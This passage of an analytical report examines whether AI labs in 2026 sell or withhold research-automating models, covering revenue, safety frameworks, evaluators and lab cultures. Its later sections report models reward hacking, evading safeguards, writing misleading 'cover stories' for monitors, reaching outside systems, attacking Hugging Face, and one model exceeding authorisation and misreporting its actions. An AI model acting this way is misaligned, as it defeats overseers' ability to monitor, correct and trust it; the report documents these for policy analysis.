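In 2026, Anthropic's own share of Claude usage rose steeply, as Patel says, but selling access also became more rewarding. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* puts annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and October's $81 billion was about nine times that. For Patel to be right about the incentives, the value of research has to be growing even faster. It may be, but nobody can observe this directly because most of the payoff lies in the future.

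A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* raised the most direct objection, asking how labs could keep revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The post's author replied that existing models might be enough for a time as more businesses adopt them. According to 吕, 34.4% of American companies paid for Anthropic's products in June, which leaves some room for adoption to grow. The author also suggested that labs could show investors their unreleased models in private, take government money, or use their models to earn money in other lines of business. The commenter thought the last option was still some time away.

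Competition limits how long a lab can rely on an old model for revenue. Customers compare a lab's public model with what other labs sell, so the lab needs to stay ahead of its rivals' products and can keep any further progress for itself. If the leader is three months ahead, it can hold back about three months of progress before customers have a reason to leave. Revenue pressure would then keep the gap between a lab's internal and public models narrow while the race is close, but not if one lab pulled away. Patel's prediction is therefore more plausible for a lab with a long lead than for the labs of late 2026, which are close together. The limit would also disappear if all the leading labs held back at once.

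Another reply in the same discussion suggested a middle course between selling the best model and selling an old one, in which labs keep fine-tuning their public models and distilling stronger ones into them. Customers would get steadily better and cheaper products, but never the largest model from the latest training run. A smaller model needs fewer chips for each answer, so it can earn more per unit of computing power, and a rival that distils it can copy only the smaller model's abilities. In the worked example, this approach would raise the income from the older model and so reduce the gain from releasing the best one.

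This is harder to sustain when a competitor offers its full-sized model, because customers with the hardest problems are often willing to pay for the best answer. A lab can charge a very high price to meet that demand without opening the model to everyone. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that prices of frontier models will rise anyway, partly because the chips that run them will have more valuable uses. A model could then be for sale to the public but too expensive for most outsiders to use at the scale that the lab's own researchers do.

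## What the labs' written safety rules require before release

A lab that wants to sell a model still has to follow its own safety framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Most thresholds concern what customers might do with a model. For instance, if a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the lab adds classifiers before launch. Such thresholds are poorly suited to automated research, because the main users are the lab's own staff and the risk begins before anyone outside the lab has access.

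A threshold alone is a poor guide to whether a lab will release a model, because crossing it may require the lab to hold the model back or only to publish a report. It also matters whether the requirement applies once the lab uses the model internally, who judges whether the lab has crossed the threshold, and whether the lab may relax its rules when a competitor goes ahead.

### Thresholds for automated research

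Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic reaches its research threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

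The second route applies only if Anthropic sees capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. And if the trend continues, it must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

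Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of $3 \times 3 = 9$. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of $9^2 = 81$. If computing power only tripled that year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve by three years' worth, as in Cotra's calculation, and researchers' productivity would have to rise by even more.

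OpenAI calls its equivalent category "AI self-improvement". The April 2025 version of its rules, introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels for it. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

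| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace that counts as crossing | Twice the earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause | Five times the 2024 rate (Critical) |
| Main evidence | Trends across several models, and a judgement about their cause | Ability of a single model, or the pace of improvement |
| What becomes due | Security research, logging, alignment tests and reports | Stronger security at High; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
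| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, mainly through reporting | Yes, at Critical |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| If competitors go ahead | Anthropic does not promise to follow its strictest recommendations alone | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

The same speedup can therefore trigger one lab's rules but not another's. METR's central estimate, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, is right at Anthropic's threshold and well below OpenAI's Critical level, although the two labs measure from different baselines. OpenAI's High level is much easier to reach, and the company's "research intern" of September 2026 sounds close to it.

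Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, has a threshold for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before both large-scale internal use and release. The frameworks that Meta and xAI published in 2025 had no threshold for automated research. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, so forecasters may need to check for newer versions.

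### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's policy requires a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applied the research threshold to the models the company had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to sell Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy therefore covers some models that customers may never get, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

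Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than in February, and that its best tests of research tasks had become saturated. That left the pace of progress as the main evidence.

Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet think AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had other causes. But it thought its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

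METR reviewed an unredacted version of the report and calculated that its private figures implied a speedup of 1.97, Zinner writes. At that pace, Anthropic would fall short of the threshold of 2 by 0.03 years of ordinary progress each year, or about 11 days. Nobody can measure AI progress that finely, as the wide interval around METR's later estimate shows, so 1.97 gives no real assurance that Anthropic was below the threshold.

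METR concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July, but did not find that it had. Most of the researchers who worked on the question at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The dispute was over a close judgement, and METR did not accuse Anthropic of ignoring a clear result.

Even if the threshold has been crossed, METR can still agree that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, because the threshold is an early warning. It concerns how fast models are improving, whereas the danger from today's models depends on what they can do, what they tend to do and how well the lab monitors them. Faster improvement mainly gives the lab less time to prepare for the next models.

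Anthropic changed its position in November. On 9 November it released Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second where the research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

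The rule is more useful because it allows expectations to count. Benchmarks show a speedup only after the research behind it is finished, so a lab that waits for them will react late. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

### What Anthropic must do at the threshold

On reaching the threshold, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats from people or models. It must also test its models' alignment systematically, look for ways around its own safeguards and publish its findings, subject to outside review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets.

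The one item Anthropic finished before it declared the threshold met was an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October. Anthropic compared the system with the outsiders it had paid to look for jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

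Nothing in this programme forbids a release. The tougher measures are in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, and internal controls that even a lab's chief executive could not get around. The lab would also need strong evidence that its models had not acquired dangerous goals.

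Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were stricter about deployment. Under version 2, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its industry recommendations. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence. This argument has some force when labs are close in capability, but every lab can make it, and if they all do, none will pause.

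Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It would then hold back development and deployment until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions before continuing. The first condition is hard to meet because American labs are only months apart, and the second fails if even one competitor with such a model can't make a strong safety argument.

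The November determination also fits these clauses poorly, because they cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the research threshold. The company now treats that threshold as met because of what it expects, but judges that its newest released model has not crossed it. Anthropic can therefore have met the threshold without having any current model to which the clauses apply. The same definition helps determine when a risk report must have outside review, which is required only if the redactions would also prevent a reader from judging Anthropic's conclusions.

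The written duties are a minimum, and Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's written commitments alone would not have been enough to predict this pause.

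The policy also sets different reporting rules for release and internal use. When Anthropic puts a significantly more capable model on sale, it must publish an analysis of the risks. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater research or misalignment risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish the analysis. Staff can therefore use a new model for weeks before outsiders learn anything about its risks.

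### OpenAI's requirements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI trains its models in environments without internet access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

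These precautions can delay a release indirectly, because a model that escapes its test environment or does badly on alignment tests may need more work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's formal condition for release. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI first applied its Critical level in 2026, for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach that level. An unreleased model had also accessed outside systems during an internal test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial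 and error, and began rewriting the framework.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, still citing the April 2025 framework. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for release and now sells Astra models to the public. Reaching the framework's highest threshold led to a pause in training and extra safeguards, but not to a permanent hold.

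A threshold for automated research might lead to a different outcome. Classifiers can stop customers from using a model to attack computers, which addresses much of the danger from release. They do not stop a lab's own staff from using the model to build its successor too quickly. Withholding the model from customers would not stop them either, though it would keep that ability from rivals. It therefore makes more sense for rules on automated research to limit internal use than to limit sale.

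Some of OpenAI's other rules apply before release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, covers some internal deployments when a model might get around human oversight. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, and it was still writing the framework that would turn the idea into a rule.

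OpenAI also wants competitors to accept the same limits. It proposes that labs show their safeguards work before they pass each agreed capability level (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, ai-today.org, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the capability level or the pass mark. Under its existing framework, OpenAI may loosen its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that this does not raise the overall risk (*OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, The Decoder).

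### What embedded evaluators can do

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors whose access to a lab is similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's decision to admit them as voluntary and unilateral. The company announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

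The right to publish was a change from METR's earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the later review of automated research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell where evidence is missing.

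In November, OpenAI admitted four organisations to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also provide for interviews with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to settle disputes.

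None of these published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If they justify a release largely by the risks that competitors already impose, they also need approval from the board and from the trust that elects most of its members. OpenAI's protocols cover access and publication and leave deployment decisions to the company.

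An evaluator's influence therefore comes from what it publishes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then issued an updated review in which it anticipated revisions by Anthropic. But outside reviews take time. METR published its assessment of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered and four days before Anthropic released a newer model.

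### How the rules can fail

Much of the language in these frameworks leaves room for honest people to disagree about the same data. Anthropic has to decide whether it is "plausible" that automation caused much of a speedup, and its promise to delay when it is ahead depends on "clear evidence" about competitors' private research. But precise tests become outdated as models improve. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024 because the most accurate ones kept changing.

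Labs also change their thresholds as they approach them. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically faster progress. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the research threshold in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other constraints keep the overall pace from increasing.

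This revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the date on which Anthropic applied the threshold in its August report. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not strong evidence of that. The company published the change and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even so, it chose the reading that is harder to meet, and did so shortly before it had to judge whether it had met the threshold. The board must consult the trust and approve any change to the policy, but no one outside the company's own governance has to approve it.

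A lab can misjudge itself even when it means well. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The company had not noticed for eleven months. It also told investors in November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened.

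The case for self-reporting is that outsiders would otherwise know even less. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. At least 200 employees must receive the full version of each report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm must check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its judgements were right.

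Anthropic has acknowledged that rules about individual models may not be enough. In an October roadmap, it planned to produce a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Such a framework could limit how quickly the lab's own staff move from one model to the next, which a rule about when to sell a model cannot do.

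## How labs differ in culture and business model

Safety frameworks leave many release decisions to a lab's leaders, so a forecaster needs to know what those leaders believe, who pays for their research and whether anyone can overrule them. The leading labs differ in all three respects, and in what they have done with strong models so far.

| Lab | What its leaders say | Where the money comes from | Who can stop a launch | Record |
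|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Careful labs should stay at the frontier, but may have to hold back | Mostly companies that pay by use | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Mythos for vetted users, Fable for the public; paused new general releases in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Everyone should have access to AI | Subscribers, business customers, investors | Its leadership, or a safety committee of the board | Released a Critical-level model with safeguards; cancelled a later version |
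| Google DeepMind | AI that improves AI is speeding up releases | Google's advertising and cloud computing | Google's executives | Used a research tool internally, then offered it to selected customers |
| Meta | Once for open weights, now wary of them | Advertising | Mark Zuckerberg | Moved from open weights towards closed models |
| xAI | Older models should become open | Investors, subscribers | Elon Musk | Sells new models; has published the weights of some old ones |
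| Safe Superintelligence | The company will have one product, a safe superintelligence | Investors | Its leadership | Planned no earlier product |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Open weights win users and talent | A hedge fund (DeepSeek); online shopping and cloud computing (Alibaba) | Company leaders and the Chinese government | Open weights, though Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed |

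### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has announced its plans for automated research in more detail than most labs. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that OpenAI would have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these goals as the core of the company's research programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. By its own measurements, OpenAI met the first goal on time. Unlike the intern, the automated researcher would set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

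The intern seems to be a level of ability rather than a separate model. OpenAI's announcement did not name a model, and most of its evidence concerned the coding agents that its researchers use every day. By mid-August, those agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

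OpenAI did not say in its September announcement whether it would sell the intern or the researcher, and its broader plans contain evidence for both possibilities. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, write in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI should be available to everyone "to use as much as they need". They list the automated researcher and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth as separate goals (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level). They describe the researcher as working alongside OpenAI's own staff, especially on alignment, and the personal AGI as what the public will get.

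In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. A company that builds an automated researcher for this reason has an obvious incentive not to sell it to rivals. Pachocki also expects defence against dangerous AI to be a primary focus of what OpenAI deploys, so security teams might get access before the public does. Scientists could also get early access, since OpenAI is already giving 100,000 academic researchers free use of its frontier models through 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*.

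OpenAI has considered selling research agents before. Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents* summarises a March 2025 report in The Information about a planned $20,000-a-month agent for PhD-level research. OpenAI had told some investors that agents of all kinds could eventually bring in 20% to 25% of its revenue. The plan is too old to be much evidence about the intern, but its price can be compared with the value of the agent work OpenAI's own researchers use. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher now uses more than $600 of agent work a day, or about $13,000 over 21 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 a day, or about $150,000 a month. OpenAI could therefore sell a research agent for $20,000 a month and still give customers far less agent work than its own heaviest users get.

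Some of the abilities of OpenAI's research intern may already be on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before announcing the intern, and customers can also use the company's coding agents. A forecaster who waits for a product called "research intern" could miss a gradual release of these abilities.

### Holding back at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tends to delay strong models rather than withhold them. When it paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, it already planned to release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It released Astra in September but limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

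OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what the user had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. According to Constantin (2026), in *'We now have an AI research intern'*, Altman put the decision in the "abundance of caution category". But OpenAI gave up little by cancelling, since it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The episode shows that OpenAI will drop a disappointing update, which is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a large advance.

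Anthropic's leaders see commercial success as part of their safety strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that the company wanted to show that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that competitors would compete on safety too. He calls this a "race to the top". A lab that sold nothing would have much less influence of this kind, so Anthropic's caution doesn't imply a general preference for secrecy. Amodei now wants all labs to improve their models more slowly, though not to halt training. He says labs should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have.

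Neither company has consistently been more cautious than the other. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models less than a month after OpenAI began selling a new flagship model.

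OpenAI has the stronger formal check on its executives. When Delaware's attorney general allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, one condition was that a safety committee of the board could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permitted it. But boards can find such powers hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, in a dispute that was not about a particular launch. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its employees, who might have similar influence over a launch they thought was dangerous.

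### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether it was still safe to release their strongest models, which many employees doubted. More than two dozen sources told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. These models had advanced quickly in AI research, mathematics, science and cybersecurity, and the sources described them as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

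Mills gives two technical reasons for this. First, labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Second, researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

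Insiders disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to use future frontier models only inside the company rather than release them to the public. Some thought a company could do this and still serve customers by offering products for business, science and mathematics.

Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson gave the example of delaying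 a recent model's pre-training, the first stage of training, to allow for more security.

The article's headline calls the models "too powerful to ever release", which goes further than the evidence in the article. The sources described a debate, and neither company had announced a decision to keep its future models internal. Mills does not name the models, publish test results or estimate how many employees share these fears. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies, and the most worried may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources may work at neither company, since the debate extended to outsiders.

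It is also unclear whether executives who put profit first would release a model or keep it. They might sell a dangerous model too early. But if Patel is right about the labs' incentives, they might expect to earn more by using the model privately to build the next one. Employees who worry about profit could fear either outcome.

Anthropic's pause at the end of November makes the article more credible, because the company acted on much the same concern. OpenAI's experience that summer also supports the Anthropic spokesperson's point about internal models, since keeping one from customers did not make it safe. During internal work, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An unreleased model played a key role, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026).

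### Labs that depend less on selling access

Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising and cloud businesses, so it could afford to withhold a model for longer than OpenAI could. But so far it has mostly used the faster progress that Kavukcuoglu described to release Gemini models sooner. Google also has billions of users it can offer each new model to.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini to search for better algorithms, is a closer precedent for a research-automating model. When Google announced it in May 2025, a scheduling method it had discovered had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year, freeing up an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power. AlphaEvolve had also cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google offered the system to selected cloud customers in December 2025, more than a year and a half after it began benefiting from the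 system itself.

Meta changed its policy on releasing models even though Mark Zuckerberg remained in charge. In July 2024, he argued for open weights and pointed out that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Giving away its Llama models therefore cost Meta little revenue and put pressure on companies that did sell access. A year later, after setting up a lab to pursue superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta has since moved towards closed models. Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason, but Meta was also spending far more on AI and had more to lose by giving the results to competitors. He controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders could not have forced or prevented the change.

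xAI, which Elon Musk controls, sells its newest models and has published the weights of some older ones. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. This gives outside researchers something to study without giving competitors xAI's best work. A promise from xAI to open a model is therefore weak evidence about when the public will get its current best one.

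Safe Superintelligence has the simplest policy, which is to make superintelligence its first and only product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company on this plan to keep it free of short-term commercial pressure. Investors had put in about $3 billion by April 2025. But Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that the plan might change if superintelligence took longer than expected, and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI. Even if the company kept to the plan, he expected to release superintelligence gradually.

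### Chinese open-weight labs

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with open weights and a licence that let almost anyone use, change and sell it. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and described open release as more a matter of culture than of commerce. DeepSeek could afford to act on that view because Liang also runs a hedge fund that pays for the lab.

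Alibaba has a more conventional business reason for publishing many of its Qwen models, since developers who build on them may then rent computing from its cloud business. It has kept the weights of some of its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, private and sold access to them instead. This suggests that the company uses open weights to win customers and treats its most valuable models much as American labs do.

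Open weights also suit companies that are short of chips. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, and customers who download a model don't need the lab's chips to run it. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can run the model themselves. China's proposed export controls on AI could give the government more say over what these labs offer abroad.

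### How much culture explains

Incidents and test results have so far been a better guide to what Anthropic and OpenAI release next than either company's philosophy. The two companies face similar commercial pressures, need the same scarce chips and answer to the same government. Their leaders talk about release quite differently, yet both have sold strong models with safeguards, limited the most dangerous features to selected users and paused when they were worried. Each has also changed position within a few months, usually after an incident or a test result. If culture were the main influence on release, the two would have behaved less alike and kept their policies when circumstances changed.

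Meta's change of policy also counts against culture as an explanation, because its approach to release shifted as its ambitions and spending grew, even though its founder stayed in control. The contrast between DeepSeek and Alibaba is better evidence for culture. Both are Chinese companies with limited access to chips, but DeepSeek has been more willing to publish its best work. However, DeepSeek's unusual funding could also explain the difference.

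A pause can also look more disruptive than it is. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments, and over the following week the computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of all computing power for training and experiments, and that the total fell by only about 2%, though the restriction may still have delayed Astra. OpenAI's two-week pause in July was more disruptive because it stopped reinforcement learning on all of the latest models the company planned to release.

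Government pressure makes it harder to infer a lab's preferences from the public record. The Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users in mid-2026, so that cutoff is not evidence of Anthropic's own preferences. A lab may also hold a model back because it expects officials to object, then present the decision as its own.

Culture probably matters most when a lab is not under financial pressure to decide one way. Safe Superintelligence could plan to sell nothing because its investors accepted that, and OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra at little cost because it had another model to sell. If a large commercial lab has a much better model, its leader's statements about openness or caution should shift a forecast only slightly, unless the lab has already given up something significant to act on them.

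### When one lab releases

A lab benefits from withholding a model only to the extent that others can't get similar capabilities elsewhere. If its internal model is six months ahead of anything on sale, and a rival releases a model only two months behind it, the lead that the lab protects by withholding falls from six months to two. The safety benefit also shrinks, because attackers can use the rival's model for much of what they would have done with the lab's.

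Open weights have a larger effect because any company with enough chips can offer the model at close to the cost of running it. Closed labs then have to charge less for models of similar quality.

In the earlier worked example, an older model brought in $4 million per unit of computing power and the lab's best model brought in $5 million. Suppose competition from an open-weight model cuts the older model's income to $3 million. If research is only as productive as today ($m = 1$, $k = 1$), the lab's gain from releasing its best model rises from $60 million to about $93 million. But the lab still stops releasing at about the same point, $m \approx 1.3$, because by then it uses nearly all its computing power for research and sells so little of the older model that its price barely matters. Cheap open models therefore put the most pressure to release on a lab that still depends on customers.

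If an open model is as good as a lab's best model, customers have little reason to pay extra for the lab's. The lab then earns less by releasing its model, but it also has no lead to protect by withholding it.

A lab with far more computing power keeps an advantage even when a research-automating model is openly released, because the model is most useful to someone who can run thousands of copies and test the ideas they produce. A rival lab with plenty of chips can do that, but a university can't. Open release could therefore help a leading lab's closest competitors most, so the lab might guard its newest model more carefully while selling better versions of its older ones.

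In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely delayed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, while competitors such as the Chinese lab Moonshot AI were releasing powerful open models, AiNews reported. Altman warned that once weights are out "they can't be pulled back". Competition gave OpenAI a reason to keep the delay short, and it published the model the following month. If the Chinese labs followed Meta towards closed models, American labs could hold more back without losing customers to free alternatives.

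## Limited releases: vetted users and blocked research tasks

A lab under pressure to release a strong model can limit the release by choosing who may use the model, or by selling it to everyone but blocking certain kinds of work. Anthropic did both in 2026, and the work it blocked included building new AI models.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to nearly 50 organisations instead of putting it on general sale, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic said it did this because AI models had become better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a head start for defenders, who could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple,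 Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage.

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill with code. This made the dangerous ability hard to separate from the coding skill that most customers would pay for.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without also selling it, and it announced no plans for a commercial release. But Anthropic said it hoped to offer abilities at this level to all its users once its safeguards were strong enough, and it did so about two months later. The lack of a sales plan therefore did not mean that Anthropic would keep such abilities from the public.

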